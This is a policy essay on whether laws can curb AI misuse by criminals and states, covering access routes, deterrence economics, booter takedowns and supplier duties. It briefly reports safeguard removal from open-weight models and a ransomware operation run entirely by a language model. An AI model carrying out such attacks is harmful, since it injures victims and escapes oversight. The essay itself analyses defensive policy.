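# Can regulation prevent the misuse of advanced AI by people and states that ignore the law?

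## What does the argument say, and about whom?

Laws regulating advanced AI put duties on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and two American states have since passed laws with transparency and safety duties for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, counts some 370 AI-related measures that state legislators introduced in 2026 alone. One aim of laws on frontier AI is to keep it from helping people who want to do serious harm, such as criminals breaking into computer networks, terrorists seeking a biological weapon or hostile governments.

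Critics often answer that no law can achieve this aim. Their argument has four steps:

1. The people, groups and governments most likely to do serious harm with AI will not obey rules about it.
2. They do not need anyone's permission, because they can copy the technology or build it somewhere the rules do not reach.
3. Rules therefore bind only those who comply, and most of those were careful already.
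4. Compliance costs time and money, so rules may leave the careful weaker against everyone who ignores them.

Versions of the argument come from very different sources. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a commentary on the RAISE bill from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, doubts that duties on developers would do much about misuse, because training a model to behave well seems to help against accidental harms such as bad advice, but much less against malicious actors who want to build bombs. The Washington Examiner's *Why Regulating AI Will be Difficult*, from early 2024, observed that the developers of freely available models could live anywhere in the world. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence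 is developing too fast*.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Suppose a criminal ignores every AI law but needs a company's servers to run the model. A law can still hinder the criminal by requiring the company to check its customers. A supplier rule is a legal duty of this sort, placed on a law-abiding firm whose goods or services an adversary needs. An adversary is any person, group, company or state that sets out to get or use AI in a way the rules forbid. Adversaries' disregard for the law is decisive only if they can do without such suppliers, which depends on how they get the technology and who they are.

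### Four routes to advanced AI

The easiest route is to use a hosted model, which runs on its developer's or a provider's servers and which users reach over the internet. The developer keeps some control after release and can update the filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use and shut the system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Measures like these, along with trained refusal and identity checks, are called safeguards. How well they work depends on how capable the user is. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 13 of 20 oversight mechanisms adequate against users of low capability and only 6 against users of medium capability.

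Adversaries do use this route. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) summarises abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Criminals and state-linked groups mostly used the models to speed up work they were already doing, such as gathering information, debugging malware, writing phishing messages and running covert influence campaigns. Novel attacks were rare, but the survey does record the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model, in July 2026.

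A second way to get a model is to download it. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run and alter the model. If the developer publishes the weights, it is called an open-weight model. Zhang stresses that nobody can undo such a release, because the developer can neither see nor stop what people do with their copies. Safeguards are also easier to remove from these models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious actors can retrain the model for harmful work or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Many users lack the skill or the incentive to do that, so the worry is about highly motivated users. Open-weight models do trail the most advanced models. Zhang cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that puts this open-weight lag at six months to a year.

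An adversary unwilling to wait could steal the weights of a frontier model and avoid the expense of training one. RAND (2024), a study of how to secure model weights, notes that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. The thief would still need processing power to run the model, priced by RAND at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, which is harder to protect than the weights. By 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked. RAND saw some protection in the size of the files, which makes copying them easier to notice, and expected them to grow a good deal. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence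 Research Institute and argues in the paper that governments should preserve their ability to halt frontier development.

The last route is to train one's own model, which takes far more hardware than the others. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the computing) to train, and only a few to run. Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the cost at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counts five to ten American firms that can manage it. A handful of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips. But Barnett also reports estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, an ability that only the richest companies can produce today comes within reach of much smaller ones in a few years. Distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger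 one, can shorten that time further.

### Five kinds of adversary

Much of the argument's appeal comes from using "bad actors" loosely, to refer to people with very little in common. Zhang proposes describing an adversary by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field (biology, say), organisation, infrastructure, money and available time.

The least capable attacker is a lone opportunist with a laptop and a grievance or a scheme for fraud. A criminal group has more resources. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a small ransomware crew as about ten people with around $1 million, their own servers and some division of labour between breaking in, negotiating and laundering the payment. The sizes loosely follow RAND's five classes of attacker. RAND's top class, the priority operations of the most capable states, involves roughly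 a thousand specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an operation has about a hundred times as many people as the small crew and up to a thousand times as much money.

Terrorist groups differ from criminals more in motive than in means. Both ignore the law but still weigh risks against rewards. *AI Integrity* (2026), which assesses who might plant hidden loyalties in an AI system, rates terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try and less likely than a state to succeed. Retaliation could destroy such an organisation, and domestic terrorists face prosecution. Criminals who want money hardly figure in the assessment, because tampering with a model earns them less than ransomware or selling stolen weights.

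Rival companies have offices, customers and bank accounts, and may obey their own country's law while getting round another's. A rival state writes its own law, and no court can sentence it. It can also wait, and it has spies and power stations.

Setting the price of each route against the means of each adversary gives a rough picture:

| Adversary | Use a hosted model | Download weights | Steal weights | Train a frontier model |
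|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone opportunist | Yes | Yes, with some skill | Hardly, unless an insider | No |
| Criminal group | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, where security is weak | No |
| Terrorist group | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Rival company | Yes, also for distillation | Yes | Perhaps, through insiders | Yes, given enough chips |
| Rival state | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the best chance of any | Yes, given enough chips |

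Three of the five groups cannot build a frontier model. They can use one only if somebody else has built it and either gives them access or the weights get out. The claim that adversaries can make the technology themselves therefore applies only to companies and states, and even they need chips that few factories can produce. Downloading supports the argument most, because all five groups can do it.

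### What "prevent" can mean

Someone who says that a law cannot prevent misuse may be denying any one of four effects. The law might stop an adversary permanently. It might delay the adversary. It might make the attempt require more money or effort, so that fewer adversaries try and fewer of those succeed. Or it might make the attempt easier to detect, so that someone can intervene or trace the culprit afterwards.

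"Criminals ignore laws" is an objection only to the first of these. Applied to law in general, it would count against every criminal statute, because people break all of them. Murderers ignore the law against murder, but every country keeps one because it can still deter some people, force others to plan more, and give the police grounds to investigate. An opponent of AI regulation therefore needs to explain why rules on AI would fail to delay, burden or expose adversaries when other rules do so.

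The routes show how regulation might delay misuse, make it harder or help detect it, even where it can't prevent it. If the safeguards on a hosted model stop a criminal gang, the gang can wait for an open-weight model of equal ability, a delay of six months to a year by Epoch AI's estimate. How much that delay helps depends on what defenders do with the time. Good security can keep a ten-person crew from stealing a model's weights, but a major intelligence service could still steal them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were able to report abuse because they could see what people did on their servers, which a developer can't do when a gang runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

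Critics have a good reply, which is that for some harms a delay or a lower success rate may help little, because a single success is a catastrophe. A law that halves the number of frauds is useful, but one that lets through a single engineered pandemic has failed at what people most wanted from it. Barnett, who supports regulation, reasons similarly. Since nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a dangerous model is gone, Barnett wants governments to prevent such models from being created. Rules can also hold back the people who obey them, and a rule that delays adversaries by a month and developers by a year would not be worth having. Distinguishing the four meanings therefore doesn't show that regulation works, but it changes the question from whether adversaries obey the rules to how much the rules hinder them compared with everyone else.

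### Koonin's three problems

Koonin's paper, which the Hoover Institution at Stanford published as a working paper in June 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the sceptical case. Steven Koonin is a physicist and a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, and the paper is more careful than the slogan. It begins by separating two things that "regulate AI" runs together. Rules on the use of AI, in hiring, lending, medicine or policing, are feasible, and governments already have them; Koonin has no quarrel with those. Rules on development, the research and large training runs that produce the next generation of models, are the target. Dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions take part in that work, researchers publish the methods, and compute is on sale. No single government can decide which abilities will exist. (Carnegie Endowment proposes a third object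 of regulation, the large developers as companies, which fits neither half of the distinction neatly.)

Koonin argues that three problems follow. One is verification, or checking whether a party keeps an agreement. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and reactors, which satellites and air samples can reveal. Biological weapons are harder to detect, though firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Koonin considers AI the hardest of the three to verify. From outside, a data centre training a language model looks like one forecasting the weather, and a model's weights can be sent across the world in seconds. A determined actor needs only a credit card and a cloud account.

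That last claim is hard to reconcile with Barnett's estimate of tens of thousands of chips. It holds for running a downloaded model and for training a modest one (Koonin's own example has 70 billion parameters), but the paper is about frontier models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also reaches the more hopeful conclusion that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology.

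The next problem Koonin raises is self-interest. States sign agreements and defect when compliance hurts them, as Koonin thinks they did with the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate accords. The temptation is greater with AI, because it brings military power as well as wealth. Open societies would comply openly and closed ones only when it suited them, so a treaty would restrain the wrong side. This is the fourth step of the argument, that rules hand the lead to a rival, applied to states. Yet some of Koonin's own examples are partial successes in restraining states in matters of life and death, and they count against the argument if "prevent" can mean reducing misuse as well as stopping it entirely. Koonin writes that nuclear nonproliferation slowed the spread of the bomb without preventing it, and calls the Chemical Weapons Convention "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing".

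The remaining problem is domestic politics. Most countries gave up nuclear weapons without losing much that their citizens would miss. But AI already helps with drug discovery, radiology, weather forecasts and software, and Koonin expects oncologists, farmers, teachers and eventually everyone else to oppose restraint. No administration could resist them for long, and Koonin calls restraint "probably unsustainable".

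American opinion in 2026 gives this forecast little support so far. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of about three points. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports similar results from February, with 63% saying too fast and 2% too slowly. YouGov (2026) found the parties closer together in a poll that ended on June 1, at 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. The size of the party gap is therefore uncertain, but AP-NORC and YouGov both found a majority in each party. Ortutay and Sanders add that about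 eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high importance to keeping AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

Koonin anticipated this kind of evidence and argues that public resistance is overwhelmingly about AI's uses and side effects, such as energy use, biased hiring tools, surveillance and fake media. On this view, the resistance doesn't show that Americans want their country to leave the frontier of AI development. Some polling is consistent with this. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico survey in which 29% named higher electricity bills as their main concern and 24% named blackouts, ahead of the 21% who named job loss. A government could address the complaints about bills and blackouts by improving power lines, without restricting the training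 of frontier models.

Still, the AP-NORC and Pew questions were about the pace of AI itself, and wanting human control is different from objecting to electric bills. The polls don't measure how much people would give up for restraint. Respondents give up nothing by saying "too fast" to an interviewer, and 39% of the AP-NORC sample trusted neither party to handle AI, which is a poor basis for any long-term policy. Barnett, who wants restraint, shares part of Koonin's worry and expects restraint to get harder politically as economies and armies come to depend on AI. Barnett proposes limiting the training of new models while letting people go on using existing ones, so the oncologist would keep the diagnostic tool. Most rules now in force require much less than that. A duty to publish a safety plan, for example, takes nothing away from farmers. The beneficial-applications problem may prove right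 as a prediction about a more dependent society, but it does not show that restraint lacks public support now, and it hardly applies to rules that let development continue.

Koonin rejects approval before release and wants the United States to keep its lead as a goal in itself, but still supports a binding rule on frontier developers. They would have to keep detailed records of what their models can do, attempts to break their safeguards, safety evaluations and incidents, and open those records to a designated government body. Koonin's condition is that nobody should mistake this duty for control over what the rest of the world builds. Koonin also sees merit in a proposal to supervise AI companies as examiners supervise banks, with power to demand fixes. The other recommendations are defence (hardened infrastructure, secure weights), public money for research into how models work inside,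 and narrow international agreements on things like AI-designed pathogens.

### The milder version: existing law is enough

Other opponents of new rules claim only that existing law already covers misuse, not that law is powerless against it. In 2023 NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, circulated a one-page chart that paired harms with the bodies or laws already dealing with them: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for biased hiring, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission for deception, copyright law for stolen works, and civil suits and state revenge-porn laws for deepfakes. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, Perault (2025) compared AI to a hammer, since the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no special regime for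 how hammers are made. Perault argued that rules on model-building burden small firms and do not change whether a criminal is liable for fraud.

Chisholm gave the position its current form in October 2026, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*. Chisholm argues that fraud is illegal with or without AI, that wire-fraud and identity-theft statutes cover voice cloning, and that negligence law applies to those who build AI as well as those who deploy it. Chisholm's best example is a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy its chatbot had made up. On this view, judges learn from real disputes like that one, while a legislature writing in a panic has to guess.

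This position is strong for everyday harms, and it is a useful check on bills that duplicate existing offences. But it is hard to combine with the claim that criminals ignore laws, which often accompanies it. If the threat of punishment affects no criminals, fraud statutes won't deter those who use AI, and if it affects some, a new rule might affect them too. Perault is right that a duty on developers doesn't change the criminal's liability, but such a duty is meant to change whether the criminal gets help from AI.

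Air Canada, one of the examples, can be found and has a reason to pay. Courts apply ordinary law after the damage, to a defendant whom someone can identify and bring before them. Few terrorist groups and no rival state fit that description. NetChoice's chart does not cover a cyberattack on a power grid or a biological weapon. Chisholm does leave room for such cases, saying that where a danger seems to call for a rule before anyone gets hurt, lawmakers should name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to it.

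Meeting that standard requires facts that are missing from both the slogan and its rebuttal. Which of the five adversaries, if any, does the threat of punishment deter? When a buyer ignores the law, can a duty on the seller make up for it, as it might with chips or hosted models? The claim that adversaries will get the technology anyway depends on how well safeguards hold against skilled users, what a downloaded model lets people do that they could not do before, and whether export controls, the legal limits on selling technology abroad, have slowed the rivals they target. If rules bind only those who comply, it matters whether the rules change their behavior and whether they lose their lead by complying. No domestic law can reach a rival state, so it also matters whether that state would ever accept limits that others could check.

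## When do penalties deter?

Economists who study crime treat breaking the law as a choice that depends on what a person expects to gain and lose by it, whereas the claim that criminals ignore laws treats disobedience as a fixed trait. Gary Becker published the standard model in 1968, in an article reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974). He agrees with the sceptics that "obedience to law is not taken for granted", but he argues that some people become criminals because they stand to gain or lose different amounts from crime than other people do, while their basic motives are the same. If that is right, a government can change how many people offend by changing what they stand to lose.

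In the simplest version, a person commits an offence when

*gain > probability of punishment × size of punishment*

The gain is what the offence brings in beyond what the person could have made lawfully in the same time. The size of the punishment is its monetary cost to the offender, so a prison sentence counts as lost earnings plus the amount the person would pay to stay free. Becker's full version allows for attitudes to risk. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment, p the probability of conviction and U the value (utility) the offender gets from money, then the expected value of offending is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y). For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf, which gives the simple rule.

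Suppose a fraudster could make $50,000 more from a voice-cloning scam than from honest work. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) If the chance of conviction is 5% and the punishment is equivalent to losing $400,000, the expected punishment is $20,000, so the scam is profitable. It would stop being profitable if the chance of conviction rose above 12.5%, or if the punishment rose above $1 million. Banks and AI providers could also make it unprofitable, without any change in the criminal law, by blocking enough attempts to bring the gain below $20,000.

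Suppose a company can save $20 million by skipping a safety test the law requires. Inspectors would catch it 40% of the time, and the fine is $1 million. The expected fine is $400,000, a fiftieth of the saving, so a company that cares only about money skips the test. A fine above $50 million would make running the test cheaper. If inspectors caught only 5% of skipped tests, the fine would have to exceed $400 million.

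The simple rule depends only on the product of the chance and size of punishment, so a government could try to save money on police and courts by catching few people and punishing them very hard. Becker calculated that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy for society would make the chance of conviction close to zero and the punishment extremely severe. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly. But the policy fails if offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, as experienced judges had long believed.

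### Getting caught matters more than the sentence

Later research mostly agrees with the judges. *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence by Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people and that the severity of the punishment adds much less. One likely reason is that people who are arrested can lose their job, their reputation and their family's good opinion before any court sentences them.

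Nagin's evidence on severity includes natural experiments. American teenagers face much harsher courts from the day they legally become adults, usually at 18, so if severity deters, offending should drop on that birthday. Researchers who followed young offenders in Florida found no measurable drop. In a national survey, young men put their chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they came of age, but there was no convincing sign that they committed less crime. Another team found no effect from long federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia.

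California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years to life for a third felony, is weaker evidence of deterrence than it first appeared. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that people with two strikes were arrested less often than similar people with one. Roodman (2017), in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, part of a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, converted this into an elasticity of −0.12, meaning that a 10% longer sentence went with 1.2% fewer arrests. Roodman then obtained the original data and found that the people with two strikes had started with fewer past arrests (7.57 on average, against 8.53). Almost all of the apparent deterrence was in drug offences, with essentially none in the violent and property crimes counted in the national crime rate.

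Roodman did find one case where severity seems to have worked. In 2006 Italy released about 22,000 prisoners, over a third of the total, on the condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would also serve the rest of their old sentence. Prisoners with 10% more time left on their old sentence had 7.4% fewer convictions. The threat was unusually personal because each prisoner knew exactly how many months another serious crime would add, whereas few people know when a legislature has changed the maximum sentence for fraud.

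Changes in the chance of detection have larger effects. In 2005 Denmark allowed its police to add anyone charged with a serious offence to their DNA database, and within months an offender's chance of registration rose from 4% to almost 40%. In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø compared people charged just before and just after the change. Registration cut reoffending in the first year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%, and the effect lasted at least three years. They estimate that a 1% rise in the chance of detection reduces crime by 2.7%, several times the response to longer sentences, even in the Italian case. These people had already been charged and identified, so the result is weak evidence about unidentified offenders on another continent.

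Studies of police numbers agree that more police means less crime. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed two decades of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Where officers patrol matters too. In one randomised experiment that Nagin describes, doubling patrols at the worst addresses cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Seven of nine evaluations of such patrols found significant reductions, and none found that much crime had moved nearby. This is evidence against the assumption that a determined offender always finds another way, at least for street crime.

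Penalties also deter only as long as people believe they will be enforced. After Britain set a legal alcohol limit for drivers in 1967, deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell sharply, then began climbing back. Publicity probably made drivers overestimate their risk of being caught, and they then learned from experience that it was low, since in 1970 the police gave one breath test for every two million vehicle miles. Roodman takes this explanation from the sociologist Laurence Ross.

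The size of the penalty still matters. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the near-certain prospect of a short spell in jail made people pay, and Nagin concludes that certain punishment deters only if the punishment is unpleasant. Cambridge Blog's *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025), by two scholars with a book on the subject, argues that most research misses how certainty, severity and speed work together. In the formula, the product is small if either factor is small, so a one-dollar fine would deter almost nobody even if an inspector caught every violation.

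### Who escapes the model

Penalties deter only people whom the authorities can identify and reach, and who have something to lose. An anonymous attacker abroad may be so unlikely to be punished that no sentence, however severe, would deter them. Most of the research above concerns people within reach of the local police. Nagin thinks police deter mainly by being visible where a crime might happen, and evidence from Denmark suggests that this works better against some crimes than others. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which is more like offences committed by computer, changed much less.

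Other offenders are easy to find but cannot pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses $30,000, the same as if the damage had been $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful they are. In Shavell's model, when the law holds people liable for every accident, those with very few assets take no care, and above that level care increases with wealth. A rule that excuses anyone who took proper precautions works better, because the precautions may cost even a fairly poor firm less than losing everything it has.

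A company developing dangerous technology can cause far more harm than it can pay for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI start-up worth $10 million could cause a $1 billion disaster, and a $1 million precaution would cut the chance of it by one percentage point. The precaution saves society $10 million on average. It saves the start-up only $100,000 on average, because the start-up can't lose more than the $10 million it is worth. A manager who considers only liability therefore won't buy it.

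Governments can require firms to hold a minimum of assets or buy insurance so that they can pay for harm they cause, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, points out drawbacks to both. Asset requirements may shut out small firms whose work is valuable. Insurance improves safety when the insurer can see how careful its customer is, but can reduce it when the insurer can't. Few insurers today could judge whether a developer had properly tested if its model could help someone make bioweapons, though they might learn to.

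A third difficulty is that some people accept prison or death. In Becker's model, a punishment is as severe as the offender feels it to be, so a life sentence does not deter an attacker who expects to die in the attack. Longer sentences will not deter such a person either, but a higher risk of failure may, since someone willing to die for a cause usually wants the attack to succeed. Catching plotters beforehand prevents the attack whether or not they fear prison.

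Agents of a hostile state have the best protection from punishment. Their government won't arrest them for doing their job, and it may refuse to extradite them. It also pays them for acts that a foreign court would punish, which adds to their incentive to commit them.

### What happened when police shut down attack services

Cybercrime is the closest measured case to AI misuse, and the most thorough measurements concern websites known as booters. For a few dollars a month, booters let customers knock targets offline by flooding them with traffic, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Customers need almost no skill. Many are teenagers, who use the services against opponents in online games or to disrupt school exams. Booters resemble AI in that a paid service replaces expertise. Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025), in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, argue that generative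 AI goes further, because people with little technical knowledge can now do alone what once required buying help from other criminals.

In December 2018, police in several countries seized the web addresses of 15 booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. Attacks fell, then recovered within weeks. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes one service whose operators had registered a spare address in advance. Three days after the seizure, the new address was among the million most visited on the web.

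The police tried again on a larger scale four years later. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. American police charged six people and British police arrested an 18-year-old. Britain's National Crime Agency also ran fake booters that warned anyone who signed up. In May 2023 the police seized 13 more addresses.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, some of whom had helped the police choose targets, measured the results. They collected two years of attack records from four sources and fitted a statistical model to each, allowing for long-term trends and seasonal swings, so that they could compare attacks after a seizure with the number they would otherwise have expected. All four sources showed a fall after the first wave:

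| Source of the count | Attacks a week before | Attacks a week after |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot, another network of decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Netscout, a security company (the type of attack most typical of booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| The booters' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million |

The counts differ so much because each source covers a different part of the internet and defines an attack differently. Vu and colleagues put the overall drop at 20–40%. It lasted six weeks at most. These figures may overstate the effect of the police action, since attacks often dip around Christmas anyway. The second wave had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

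Individual services took longer to recover than the market did. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned after a median of 19 hours, but their new addresses got 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. All 11 booters hit in the second wave returned, typically within two days. New small services seem to have met much of the demand. The two largest survivors, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, stayed open throughout.

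These are poor results for website seizures, but they don't show that users can't be deterred. Ordinary customers still faced little risk, because police generally prefer to warn users, who they believe are mostly minors, and to prosecute operators. It would have been feasible to catch many customers, since only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy, a relay that conceals the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

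Cheaper measures aimed at users had some success. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people in Britain who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped. Vu and colleagues also found that users of a large hacking forum now talk more about the risk of arrest than five years earlier, and no longer commonly believe that booters are legal.

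In *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Light Blue Touchpaper post about the study, the researchers count it as a win if booters stop being a casual tool for teenagers and become a niche product for committed criminals. The comparable gain for AI misuse would be fewer opportunists. That would be a real gain, but the sceptics worry most about the committed criminals who would remain.

Results from booters should not be applied to hackers who work for a foreign government. Governments can indict these hackers or impose sanctions on them. The model suggests that an indictment raises the chance of punishment only if the hacker travels to a country willing to make the arrest, and that sanctions hurt only if the hacker has money or business within their reach. An officer who stays at home and is paid in local currency can avoid most of the effect of both. Some hackers do want foreign holidays, careers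 or bank accounts, so these measures may deter some of them, but theory gives little reason to expect a large effect. Publishing a hacker's methods may help more, because it makes the next intrusion easier to recognise even if nobody ever stands trial.

### The company is the easiest party to deter

A large AI company has none of these protections. Everyone knows its name and where its offices are. Regulators can demand its records and question its staff, some of whom may report a violation themselves. It has assets to seize and customers to lose. Only a handful of firms can train frontier models, so a regulator could watch all of them, whereas police can't watch every burglar. That makes a high probability of detection, the part of the formula with the best evidence behind it, unusually easy to achieve.

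Fines suit companies as well. Becker points out that prison harms the prisoner and costs the public money, whereas a fine moves money from the offender to everyone else and costs society little beyond collection. Companies probably also face some harms like those Nagin describes for people after an arrest, since an investigation can frighten off investors and recruits before the company is fined.

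This case for deterring companies rests on theory, since the experiments on patrols, sentences and DNA did not involve corporations. It also depends heavily on the penalty being large relative to the gain. A firm that expects billions from releasing a model before its rivals can treat a fine of a few million as a fee. To prevent this, a legislature can tie the fine to revenue or let the regulator halt sales, which removes the gain. Managers may still gamble if they get the bonus and shareholders pay the fine, so the law may need to penalize individuals too. A firm can also hide a violation that leaves no trace outside its own computers, and detection is then much less likely than one would expect from the number of inspectors.

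Shavell's problem applies even to the largest companies when the harm is extreme. No company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to take care. A penalty for skipping a precaution, such as a test, avoids this problem. The authority can impose it before anyone is hurt, in an amount the company can pay, and needs to prove only that the company did not do the test.

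### Why the AI system is not the one to punish

Frontier models increasingly act as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the immediate cause of some harm may be a series of steps that no person chose. The economic model of deterrence does not apply to the AI system itself. A fine requires someone who has money and wants to keep it, and an AI system owns nothing, which makes it judgment-proof in Shavell's terms. Prison takes away years of a person's life and earnings, but a developer can switch a model off and run a thousand copies of it the next day.

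A developer can train a model to avoid illegal acts, or even to treat a described penalty as a reason against them. This could work well, and it could matter more for safety than any fine. The behavior would come from the training, though, so the law would affect it by influencing the developer, who decides whether to do the training and how carefully to test the result. The person or company running the system similarly decides what tasks to give it, what accounts and tools it can use, and whether anyone monitors it. Both the developer and the operator can respond to a penalty in the ordinary way.

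Fiorinelli and Zucca find that European cybercrime law and the EU's AI Act do not directly address the use of generative AI for crime. They consider creating new offences for people who misuse it and requiring developers and providers to reduce the risk of misuse. A new offence deters only fraudsters who think they are likely to be arrested, but rules for developers and providers can also hinder fraudsters who are anonymous, penniless or abroad.

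## Can rules on suppliers stop a buyer who ignores the law?

People who ignore the law still buy goods and services from people who obey it. Someone making methamphetamine needs chemicals that come from a pharmaceutical factory, and a fraudster needs a bank account. Supplier rules put the legal duty on these sellers, and they are the main reply to the objection that criminals ignore laws. They work even if the buyer ignores the law, provided that the suppliers obey it and the buyer has no other source.

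Legal scholars call such a supplier a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant who declines to sign false accounts is a standard example, because the fraud usually can't go ahead without the signature. Kraakman set four conditions for using this kind of liability:

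1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to refuse.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other sellers the market offers.
4. The law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

AI misuse probably meets the condition about weak penalties, at least for anonymous attackers abroad. It probably also meets the condition about weak motives, because although AI companies lose some reputation when their models help with a crime, most of the damage falls on strangers. Reliability and cost are harder to judge. Gatekeepers often earn their income from the clients they are supposed to check, and the employees who check them may care more about a sale than about the law. When several gatekeepers each see part of a transaction,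 each may assume that another has checked the rest.

### The arithmetic of partial coverage

Suppose that 20 firms sell something dangerous and that each refuses a forbidden order 95% of the time, independently of the others. A buyer who tries one firm has a 5% chance of success. A buyer who is willing to try them all fails only if all 20 refuse, and the chance of that is

*0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36*

The buyer therefore succeeds about 64% of the time, even though every firm is fairly careful. With *n* sellers who each refuse with probability *p*, the chance that they all refuse is *pⁿ*:

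| Each seller refuses | 3 sellers | 20 sellers | 100 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 86% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% of the time | 97% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% of the time | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

Real buyers can do better than this because they don't have to choose sellers at random. If 19 firms refuse every forbidden order and one firm never checks, a buyer who knows which firm that is will always succeed. This is the argument for universal duties over voluntary ones. A voluntary code attracts firms that were willing to check anyway, and firms that stay out may gain business because they have lower costs and ask fewer questions. A universal duty has the same weakness if a careless seller operates outside the jurisdiction it covers.

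The assumption that firms make mistakes independently also matters. If all 20 firms use the same screening software, they tend to make the same mistakes, so they will probably either all catch a disguised order or all miss it.

In the calculation so far, a refusal has no consequences for the buyer. Suppose instead that sellers report a fifth of the orders they refuse, and that each report leads to an arrest before the next order. On each attempt, the buyer has a 5% chance of success, a 19% chance of arrest and a 76% chance of being free to try again. Over 20 sellers, reporting lowers the buyer's chance of success from 64% to about 21%, even though the sellers are no better at spotting bad orders.

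### Drug ingredients

Methamphetamine is a good test of supplier rules because its makers have relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which take a large industrial process to manufacture. In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that had been providing more than half of these ingredients nationally. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and use of the drug among people under arrest by 55%. The shutdown greatly reduced the supply of methamphetamine even though producers and customers were no more law-abiding than before.

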